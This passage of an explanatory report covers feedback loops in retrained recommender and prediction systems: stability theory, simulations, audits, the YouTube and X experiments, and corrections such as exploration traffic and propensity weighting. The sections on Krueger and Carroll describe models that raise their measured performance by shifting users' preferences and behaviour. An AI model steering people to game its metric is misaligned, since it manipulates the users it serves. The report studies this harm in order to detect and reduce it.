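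Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the company choose at random among several models. Their result relies on regret, which is the total loss of the models a system has used minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

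The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so their responses can change abruptly or depend on every model they have encountered. It requires a loss function for which a no-regret algorithm exists. For any convex loss, the remaining instability after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and for squared error roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm for squared error. In the phone call example, the first model predicts that 30% of borrowers will miss payments, so staff phone them and 10% miss payments. The second predicts 10%, so staff don't call and 30% miss payments. The third predicts the average rate so far, 20%, so staff call again and 10% miss payments. Later predictions are 16.7%, 20%, 18% and so on, approaching 20%, and staff phone the borrowers in about half of all rounds.

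The prediction of 20% is then right on average, although the true figure in any one round is 10% or 30%. The loop has become stable, but borrowers do worse than they could, since calling them in every round would keep missed payments at 10%. Training on all past data would also slow the model's adjustment if interest rates changed.

#### A stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) instead assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. Quality is the stable signal. In the savings message example, the stable signal is the two openings a month that customers would make without a push.

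Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which changes the retraining rule to:

θ(next) = (2 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

With ε at 1.1 and δ at 0.5, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by 1.1 / 1.5 = 0.73, so the model's prediction settles at 5. This is too low, since customers open the message 2 + 1.1 × 5 = 7.5 times. But the proportions between messages are right, because an insurance message with a signal of 1 would settle at 2.5, half the figure for savings. Without the penalty, both predictions would grow indefinitely, and a mistake in the first model about which message was better would never fade.

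The proportions hold only if the feedback is equally strong for every message. Suppose the savings message has a signal of 2 and an ε of 0.5, while the loan message has a signal of 1 and an ε of 1.1. With the same penalty, savings settles at 2 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 2 and loans at 1 / (1.5 − 1.1) = 2.5. The loan message ranks first, although only half as many people would open it without a push.

Hardt's theorem also requires that every kind of case keep some chance of appearing in the data. Lock-in violates this condition because the app no longer shows message B to anyone. A model that finds the stable signal still doesn't necessarily serve customers, because the stable signal for clicks on the loan message may be how badly people need cash.

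The paper offers an easy way to estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. Without a penalty, the bank divides the second change in the prediction by the first. For predictions of 2, 4.2 and 6.62, this gives 2.42 / 2.2 = 1.1. A ratio above 1 means a runaway loop, so the bank could detect one after two retrainings. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed and that the samples are large enough for chance to have little effect. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for retrained models, which would help a company judge the role of chance, but only under weak feedback.

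#### Fewer deployments

The theory so far ignores the effort involved in each round, which requires the company to release a model and see how people respond. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore looked for a method that needs as few releases as possible.

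Their method repeatedly removes part of the space of possible models. It finds a stable mixture in about d × log(1/a) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of parameters and a is the instability the company will accept. It works for any convex loss and any response by customers, and the paper proves that no method can do much better when a is small. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can also average the parameters of the models in the mixture to obtain a single stable model.

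For a model with 100 parameters and a = 0.01, the formula gives about 460 deployments. The older approach would need roughly 10,000 for a general convex loss. At 18 releases a year, 460 deployments would take the bank more than 25 years, and customers would have to respond to a given model in the same way throughout. Many content-selection models have far more than 100 parameters. Researchers can use the result to see how much any method could achieve, but the bank can't use it to plan its releases.

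### Raising the measure by changing the customers

Performative prediction allows a model to lower its loss in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by splitting the loss a new model will have once it is in use:

Loss in use = loss on today's data + (loss on the data it will produce − loss on today's data)

A model can improve its measured performance by "learning" what people already want or by "steering" them towards behaviour that improves its results. For example, a bank's model is learning when it discovers which customers want to save. It is steering when its messages turn people into frequent borrowers, who then click more loan messages.

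A click rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In the earlier example, customers who were short of money clicked at a rate of 9.0% instead of 4.0%, which raised the overall rate to 4.5%. If loans leave another 10,000 customers short of money and they also click at 9.0%, the overall rate rises to 4.55%, even though the model is no better at choosing messages.

The rate can also rise because people leave. If the bank's 1,000,000 customers click 4.0% of messages on average, and 100,000 who click only 1% get annoyed and turn the messages off, the remaining 900,000 click 4.3%. The bank now gets 39,000 clicks a day instead of 40,000, but the rate its trigger uses has improved.

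#### How selection can favour models that change people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training produces models that exploit self-induced drift, which the paper calls "auto-induced distributional shift". A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. This creates an incentive to change users, but ordinary training usually doesn't reward doing so, because the training process corrects each prediction separately and ignores effects on later users.

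Adding an outer loop of selection can lead a model to influence its own future data. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the training settings. In a simple test, a model had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Ordinary training produced guesses near zero. With population-based training and many copies, the guesses often exceeded 0.5, which increased error in the current round and reduced it in the next.

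The researchers then simulated a news site with several types of reader. Whenever the system put an article at the top for a reader, that reader's type became more interested in the article's topic. Readers of each type also used the site more or less often, depending on how much they liked the top articles. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests more, and changed both their interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

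Selection increased these changes among models that were more than 60% accurate and reduced them among weaker models, which suggests that a model has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between separate simulated worlds, so that no copy stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

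The simulation assumes that the system influences readers, so it can't show how strong that influence is in reality. It does show that the way a company selects models can matter even if the measure stays the same. If the bank tried several models for a month, each on a different group of customers, and kept the one with the most clicks, it would be running an outer loop. It could end up keeping a model that happened to push more people into borrowing, even though no one had trained it to do so.

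#### Short-sighted and long-term systems

Krueger's work suggests that a system is safer if its training ignores the long term. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that short-sighted systems can change their users too. They compared two recommenders in a simulation. One maximised engagement at each step, and the other used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise total engagement over ten steps. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the recommendations made easier to satisfy.

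To detect changes in preferences, the researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions of both systems to do well on all three scores, which penalises a system for moving people's preferences:

| Score | Short-term | Long-term | Short-term with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
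|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It had moved most users to one narrow set of preferences. The short-term system moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30% and greatly improved its other two scores.

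Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which users with certain preferences behaved less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The researchers note that real settings may not have this property and that real preferences are more complex. They also wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

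A company can't observe its customers' preferences directly, so the researchers also estimated them with a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The estimates correctly ranked the long-term systems with and without the penalty but overrated the one without it. Judged by initial preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, but its true score was −0.08. The method also requires an assumption about how people choose between items, which a bank would have to check against its own data.

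The choice of baseline also matters. If a savings message persuades a customer who never saved to put money aside each month, the method penalises the system because her preferences have moved from where they started. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. A bank using it would still have to decide which changes it wanted to cause in its customers.

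## What the evidence shows about harm to customers

Theory explains how a system that retrains itself could harm customers, but not how often this happens or how serious the harm is. Researchers have four kinds of evidence to draw on:

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Model both the system and its users | How a loop could develop over years | Simulated users behave as the researchers assumed |
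| Outside audit | Record what a live system shows to real or automated accounts | What the system selects | Doesn't show how the selection affects people |
| Experiment on real users | Randomly assign people to different systems | What the difference between the systems causes | Usually short, and can miss rare harm |
| Internal company data | Link each choice and model version to later outcomes, such as missed payments | What happened to customers after each release | Outsiders can rarely check it, and without random assignment the cause is uncertain |

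Experiments on real users give the strongest evidence that a system causes harm, and simulations give the weakest. However, simulations can cover years of retraining, which is hard to do in an experiment.

### A simulation of monthly retraining

A recommender can widen the range of products each customer buys while narrowing the range all customers buy together. Suppose one customer buys only tea, another only bread and a third only soap. If a recommender leads all three to buy just tea and bread, each customer buys two products instead of one, but the group buys two instead of three.

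*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulated online shop. The simulation started from real Amazon purchases made between 2018 and 2022 by the 2,191 customers who had bought something every month. The items were 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins.

The researchers used the first six months of purchases to set up the simulation, which then ran for 24 months. Each day, the simulated customers bought as many items as the real ones had, but the simulation determined which items. The adoption rate was the probability that a customer picked from 20 recommendations. Otherwise, she picked from a list in which 40% of items were popular with everyone, 40% came from her earlier purchases and 20% were new to her. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on recent purchases. They tested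 seven recommenders, each at six adoption rates from 0 to 1.

To measure diversity, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when nearly all purchases are of one item. The table compares customers who always follow the recommendations with customers who never do, for the two recommenders that differed most:

| Change | LightGCN | NeuMF |
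|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of each customer's purchases | −11% | −35% |
| Diversity of all purchases together | −28% | About the same |
| Similarity between customers | Up to +110% | Up to −33% |

Individual customers spread their purchases more evenly with every recommender, but purchases as a whole became more concentrated with all except NeuMF. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, raised sales of niche categories too, but mainly to people who had bought from them before. The lightest buyers' purchasing hardly changed under either recommender, perhaps because the models had too little data on them.

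A feedback loop therefore doesn't have to make customers more alike, and whether it does depends heavily on the algorithm. The simulation doesn't measure whether customers were satisfied. If everyone buys vitamins, sellers of other products lose sales, but the buyers may be satisfied. Barlacchi and colleagues also left out prices and brand loyalty.

Their main result agrees with Lee and Hosanagar's experiment on a real online shop, in which recommendations made each customer's purchases more diverse but overall purchases less diverse. In other field studies that Barlacchi and colleagues cite, recommendations had the opposite effect on individuals. On Spotify, for example, they reduced the variety of what people listened to.

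### What earlier simulations assumed about users

The idea that retraining makes users more alike goes back at least to *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018), which simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item she had not chosen before. She could judge an item's value almost perfectly, but she favoured items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplied the perceived value of the item in place n by n^(−0.8), so an item in tenth place had to look more than six times as valuable as the top item to be chosen over it.

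Some similarity between users is desirable, because people share tastes. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. With repeated retraining, every recommender except one that chose at random made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, without making users better off. The users who got the least value from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. If real people behave this way, the loss falls mainly on customers with unusual tastes.

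Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, began with a million real film ratings by 6,040 people and simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining. The films that the system recommended became more popular on average with each round. A short formula explains why. If the log has D ratings, users add K more, and the recommended films are more popular than those in the log by θ, then:

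Rise in the log's average popularity = K × θ / (D + K)

Suppose a log has 1,000,000 ratings, for films with 1,000 ratings each on average. Users then accept 100,000 recommendations of films with 1,100 ratings each on average. The log's average rises by about 9 (100,000 × 100 / 1,100,000), and the next model learns from this higher average. The average keeps rising as long as the system recommends films more popular than those in its log.

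Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations, starting from ratings of which women had supplied only a quarter. Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the average of the whole, mostly male, group. But the simulated users accepted films according to their place in the list, whether or not they would have liked them, so a recommender that had learned mainly from men would almost inevitably pull women's records towards men's. Real women could have ignored the recommendations. The researchers also point out that only the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

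*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 news articles to study how simulated readers become politically polarised under repeated recommendation, and found that adjusting the recommendations slowed the polarisation.

### How a badly served group can disappear from the data

Customers who get poor recommendations may stop using a system. They then supply less data, so the next model may serve the rest of their group even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group with a simple rule:

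Next size = current size × share who stay + new arrivals

If the shares stay constant, the group settles at:

Long-run size = new arrivals / share who leave

Suppose 1,000 students and 1,000 pensioners start reading the bank's messages each month, and 10% of the readers in each group turn the messages off. Both groups settle at 10,000 readers. Then a new model happens to suit students slightly better, and later models learn from a log with more students in it:

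| Model | Students who leave each month | Pensioners who leave each month | Student readers in the long run | Pensioner readers in the long run | Overall share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits both groups equally | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% |
| Suits students slightly better | 8% | 12% | 12,500 | 8,333 | 9.6% |
| Retrained on mostly student data | 5% | 20% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 8.0% |

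Half of the pensioners have left, and the rest are leaving at twice the original rate. But the total number of readers has grown from 20,000 to 25,000 and the overall share who leave has fallen, so the bank's dashboard shows an improvement.

This spiral requires retraining. If the bank had kept the model that suited students slightly better, the number of pensioner readers would have fallen and then settled at 8,333, with 12% leaving each month. The messages would not have become any worse for them.

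Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the spiral can begin even when a model serves two equally large groups equally well. In one of their examples, a model has to use a single setting for everyone, but one group wants −1 and the other wants +1. Each person's error is the squared distance between the model's setting and the one they want, and the share who stay after each round is e^(−error). With equal groups, the best setting is 0, and 63% of each group leave in every round. If chance makes one group slightly larger, the setting moves towards that group's preference, and fewer of its members leave. The difference in size between the groups then grows by about 10% per round at first, so it doubles every seven rounds. In the end, the model serves only one group.

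In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues with two equal groups, ordinary retraining worked well at first, but in most runs the model's accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. When the researchers gave extra weight to the cases the model predicted worst, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They also surveyed 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person copied ten tweets using an autocomplete system, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Half received tweets in African-American English and half in Standard American English. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. For African-American English, the extra weight on badly predicted cases raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%.

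These answers suggest that poor service makes people less willing to stay. But nobody in the test left, and the full spiral occurred only in the simulation. The participants were also copying a dialect the researchers had assigned to them.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a live test of whether recommendations affect who leaves Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. From 10 November to 8 December 2025, the researchers compared recommendations designed to keep users on the platform with ones designed to produce as many matches as possible. They counted a user as lost if she had been active before the test but never during it. They assigned recruiters, not users, to the two versions, so one user could encounter both, which would blur any difference. A four-week comparison also can't show whether a shrinking group of users gets worse recommendations from later models.

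*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that nobody can judge a system's fairness from a single check. If the bank tested today's model on pensioners and found no problem, the next ten models could still serve them badly. It may be worth losing some clicks now to give a disadvantaged group more exposure and keep its members engaged, but the paper also warns that fairness rules help in some conditions and backfire in others.

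### Audits of what YouTube recommends

Audits record what a live system shows people, so they don't rely on assumptions about how people behave. Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that one audit found YouTube placed users, especially right-leaning ones, in filter bubbles, where people mostly see content that matches their existing views. Another examined 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones.

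*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) describes a similar split among audits that used automated accounts. In one audit, with 100,000 accounts, YouTube directed right-wing accounts to extreme content. In another, its recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an account's extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. The dates of the audits may explain some of the disagreement, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

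Even consistent audit results wouldn't show harm, because the audits use automated accounts, which have no opinions to change. Viewing records cover real people, but in one study that Liu and colleagues cite, those who watched extremist channels tended to be subscribers already, so their own preferences may explain much of what they watched.

### Experiments on YouTube videos and X's feed

To separate the effect of recommendations from people's preferences, Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 recruits in the United States. In three of them, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each later video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations had the same political slant as the previous video for some participants, and three did for the others.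 Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12 points. But people's opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), only two shifts were significant, both in the same experiment. Conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved by 0.05.

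In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

The slanted recommendations did affect viewing time in two cases. Moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another. A company that retrained its system to maximise viewing time would therefore have increased the slant for the first group and reduced it for the second, without considering the viewers' opinions.

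A longer experiment on X found a clearer effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the sample was 4,965 people, about 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans, and that the researchers paid them to keep to their assigned feed.

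People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more actively and adopted more conservative positions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) lists the main topics of this shift as political priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. A news summary, Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*, reports a 4.7-percentage-point rise in the share of people who prioritised issues that Republicans favour. The researchers found no detectable effect on which party people supported.

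Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithmic feed had led people to follow new accounts, including those of conservative activists, and posts from those accounts still appear in a chronological feed. This could also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no political effects.

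Although a change in political opinion isn't necessarily a harm, the result shows that withdrawing a system may not undo its effects. If the bank stopped showing the loan message, customers who had already borrowed would still owe the money.

### What a short experiment can miss

Liu and colleagues designed their first three experiments to detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the opinion scale. They argue that 23 minutes of exposure is a fair test because many experiments with much shorter videos or texts have changed people's opinions. The median exposure in a sample of comparable studies was 101 seconds. Their results therefore count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people.

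The experiments can't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 1% of viewers by 0.5, half the scale, and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. The bank would have the same problem if a new model pushed 1,000 of a million customers into serious debt and didn't affect the rest.

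Slow effects are also hard to detect. If each session moved opinions by 0.001, a single session would appear harmless, but the effects of 100 sessions could add up to 0.1. Some outcomes also take time to appear. Even a seven-week experiment at the bank would end before the first borrower reached the 90-day mark for missed payments.

### Whether retraining is the cause

The experiments show that a system's selections can change what people watch, which accounts they follow and, on X, some of their opinions. The retail research supports the claim that recommendations concentrate demand. But none of these studies measured debt, missed payments or other financial harm. A system like the bank's could plausibly harm customers who are short of money, but the evidence from videos, feeds and shops doesn't establish that it would.

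The evidence about retraining itself is even weaker. The researchers who studied X compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, so a model that never changed could have produced the effects. In the YouTube experiments, no model learned from the participants' choices. Barlacchi and colleagues varied how often customers followed recommendations but retrained every recommender monthly, and left the effect of retraining frequency to future work.

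Chaney and colleagues compared models trained once with models trained repeatedly. In one set of simulations, users made choices for 50 steps without a trained recommender. The researchers then trained each model once and observed another 50 steps. Users became slightly too similar after the training but soon returned to the ideal level of similarity. In the other set, the researchers waited ten steps and then trained the models at each of the remaining 90, and users became more and more alike.

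This suggests that retraining caused the harm, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The repeatedly trained models started with a fifth of the data and influenced users for almost twice as long. The models trained once could recommend only items that existed at the time of training. Since ten new items appeared at every step and users never chose the same item twice, these models probably lost influence as they aged, which may be why they looked harmless.

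Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations. In preliminary tests with repeated training, this made users better off and less alike. The problem may therefore lie in learning from uncorrected data rather than in retraining itself.

The bank could separate these causes with an experiment on four random groups of 100,000 customers, excluding anyone to whom it shouldn't offer a loan. One group would see messages chosen at random. The other three would start with the same model, which the bank had fitted to earlier random choices. The experiment would have to last for several retrainings and another 90 days. The results might look like this:

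| Group | How the bank chooses messages | Missed payments per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| A | At random | 4 |
| B | With a model that it never retrains | 6 |
| C | With a model that it retrains on group A's log | 5 |
| D | With a model that it retrains on group D's own log | 9 |

In this example, personalisation adds two missed payments per 1,000 customers (B compared with A). Newer data removes one (C compared with B), and learning from the system's own choices adds four (D compared with C). With groups of this size, even the difference of one is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the bank compared only groups B and D, it would see three extra missed payments per 1,000 customers and might stop retraining, although retraining on random choices would have reduced the harm.

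## Correcting the training data and testing a new model before release

The bank can limit the harm from a feedback loop by correcting its training data and testing each new model before using it for all customers. To correct the data, it can choose a small share of messages at random and use the results to correct the rest of the data. Choosing every message at random would give the least distorted data, but the messages would ignore everything the bank knows about its customers.

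### Exploration traffic

Engineers call these random choices exploration traffic. If the bank randomises 2% of displays, the app picks one of the 20 messages at random for those displays and shows the message with the highest predicted click rate for the rest. That makes 20,000 random displays a day, or about 1,000 for each message, so no message can drop out of the data as message B did.

Exploration also exposes underestimates. In an earlier example, the model predicted that a customer who was short of money had a 3% chance of clicking the savings message, when the true figure was 12%. Suppose the same is true of all 100,000 customers who are short of money. Random selection shows this group the savings message a total of 100 times a day, so after ten days the bank has about 120 clicks from 1,000 displays, where the model predicted 30.

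The price is a lower click rate. If customers click 2.5% of random messages instead of 4.0%, the overall rate becomes:

0.98 × 4.0% + 0.02 × 2.5% = 3.97%

The bank loses 300 of its 40,000 daily clicks, or 0.75%. The loss was smaller on a large video platform, where exploring new videos reduced overall engagement by about 0.05%, according to *Online Matching* (2023). The platform explored in only one of its recommendation slots, whereas the bank's customers see one message a day, so a random message is the only one they see that day.

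An ordinary live test would measure this loss but not the benefit of the random messages. If half of the customers get some random messages and the next model trains on everyone's data, both halves benefit from what the bank learns. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) avoids this by dividing the items as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explore 5% of the items. The bank has only 20 messages, so it could instead train a separate model for each half of the customers, using only that half's log.

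Random choices should still follow the bank's rules. If the bank withholds the loan message from anyone who is behind on a payment, it should do so in exploration traffic too. The log will then contain no data on how those customers would react to the message, and no statistical correction can supply it.

### Propensities and how to use them

A propensity is the probability that the system would choose the message it showed. With 2% exploration, the top message has a propensity of 98.1% (98% plus its share of the random choices), and each of the other 19 has a propensity of 0.1%. The bank has to log this number when the system makes the choice, because the top message depends on the model version and the customer's data, and both may have changed by the time an analyst needs the number. Methods for evaluating a model from logs treat propensities as known, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy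 Evaluation* (2026) notes that this assumption does not restrict a company that sets the probabilities itself.

With propensities, the bank can estimate how a new model would perform before using it. Let r be 1 for a click and 0 for no click, p the logged propensity, q the probability that the new model would choose the same message, and n the number of displays. The inverse-propensity estimate is:

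Estimated click rate = (1/n) × the sum of (q / p) × r

Suppose the bank wants to know what would happen if it showed everyone the insurance message. Its log covers 1,000 students, who had a 10% chance of seeing that message, and 1,000 pensioners, who had a 50% chance:

| Group | Propensity | Displays of the insurance message | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | 100 | 2 | 20 |
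| Pensioners | 50% | 500 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | | 600 | 42 | 100 |

Suppose a system serves 1,000 students and 1,000 pensioners, and that 2% of students and 8% of pensioners click on a certain message when they see it. If everyone saw the message, 5% would click. But the old system showed it to only 100 of the students and 500 of the pensioners, so the logs record 42 clicks from 600 showings, a rate of 7.0%. This is too high because pensioners are overrepresented. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the estimate by dividing each showing, and any click it received, by the probability that the system would show the message to that user. Each student who saw the message then counts as ten people and each pensioner as two, which gives 100 clicks from 2,000 showings, or 5.0%.

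#### Tiny propensities

The estimate becomes unreliable when propensities are very small. Suppose the new model disagrees with the old one about every customer. Of the day's million displays, only about 1,000 random ones match the new model's choices, and each click among them counts 1,000 times. If the new model's true click rate is 4.0%, the bank can expect 40 clicks, but chance could easily produce 30 or 50, making the estimate 3.0% or 5.0%. The bank would need about 11 weeks of logs to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, or eight days if the models disagreed about only a tenth of customers.

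Analysts can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the extreme example, a cap of 100 would turn an estimate of 4.0% into 0.4%. They can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This "self-normalised" estimate would still be about 4.0% with the cap, because the cap shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

A "doubly robust" estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct them. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of students and 8% of pensioners would click the insurance message, an average of 5.5%. Of the 100 students who saw it, two clicked, one fewer than predicted. Dividing that one click by the propensity of 10% shows that the model predicted 10 clicks too many among the 2,000 customers, or 0.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 5.0%. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing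 Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) explain that with enough data this estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. The researchers, from the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, tested it mainly on simulated data with two equally likely options, so their results don't cover tiny propensities.

Netflix has checked weighted estimates against live tests in which it removed rows of titles from some users' home pages. It compared the measured loss of engagement with an estimate from its logs. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) reports that the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in results across 11 tests. Netflix used self-normalised weights, raised any propensity below 0.0001 to that value and ignored rows with fewer than 100 observations. These few tests show that such estimates can work on a real service, but not what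 happens when a company retrains on weighted data.

### Correcting the data for the next model

The same weights can correct the training data. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, observe that past reactions influence the next recommendations only through the model's estimates of what users like. To break the loop, it is therefore enough to adjust for those estimates, which the company already has. In the basic version of their method, the new model minimises:

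Corrected loss = the sum over logged displays of (loss on that display / p)

where p is the probability that the model in use at the time would show that item to that user. Displays that the old model made likely count for little, and unlikely ones count for a lot.

In the bank's log for one day, about 981,000 displays of top messages each get a weight of 1.02, and 19,000 other displays each get a weight of 1,000. The weights add up to 20 million, one for each pair of customer and message, as if the bank had shown every message to every customer. But 1.9% of the rows carry 95% of the total weight, so the corrected model learns mainly from exploration traffic. Without exploration, those rows wouldn't exist, and weighting couldn't correct the data.

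The basic version requires every item to have some chance of appearing. Many services break this condition, for example by never recommending the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues extend the method to such cases by using data from times when the item could still appear. The extension assumes a user's reaction to an item stays the same over time and doesn't depend on what else the system recommends. This assumption fails when customers tire of a repeated message. The correction also can't undo changes in the customers themselves, such as debts from loans they have already taken.

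In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the corrected model had a mean squared error of 1.82, compared with 2.00 without correction and 1.90 for the best earlier method. In two other simulations, the correction also improved predictions, but a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better. The correction made users' recommendations less alike in one of these two simulations and more alike in the other. In the latter, training on randomly chosen items also made recommendations more alike than training on uncorrected feedback did.

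Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction through repeated retraining in a simulation or a live test. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates, and 17% measured only fairness. The live tests mostly measured performance. The review also cites simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining.

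*USD* (2025) describes a way to correct training data for items that users probably never noticed and for misleading clicks. In a one-week live test on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, the correction raised click rates by 35.4% in one section and 14.5% in another. These gains are large, but a one-week test can't show much about repeated retraining, and a higher click rate doesn't show that customers were better off. The bank therefore can't assume that a model trained on corrected data will be harmless, and it still has to test each one.

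### Release checks, from data to rollback

Each check catches faults that the earlier ones miss:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Missing fields, broken logging | Correctly recorded data that are biased |
| Test on later data | A model that fits old data but predicts new data badly | Reactions to messages the old model rarely showed |
| Results by customer group | Losses that an average hides | Groups the bank didn't define; small effects in small groups |
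| Guardrail measures | Gains in clicks that come with known harm | Harm the bank doesn't measure or can't see yet |
| Running unseen beside the old model | Crashes, slow responses, large changes in who would see what | How customers react |
| Canary release | Quick changes in customers' behaviour | Slow or rare harm |
| Full release | Faults that appear only at full scale | The model's own effect, if nobody keeps the old model for comparison |
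| Rollback | Further harm from the new model | Harm already done |

For the test on later data, the bank might train on records up to 31 May and test on the first two weeks of June. A random split would mix the two periods and make the model look better at predicting the future than it is. The bank should also use propensity weights or only exploration traffic in this test, since otherwise the old model's choices determine what the test covers. Alves and colleagues warn that a test on logged data evaluates a fixed model, whereas a live model that updates after every reaction will keep changing.

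Breaking down test results by user group can show whether a gain appears in every group. Taobao's delivery service tested a new model for eight days on 2% of its traffic, and *DeGRe* (2026) reports that the value of sales rose by 3.73% among existing users and 2.72% among new ones.

#### Guardrails and misleading proxies

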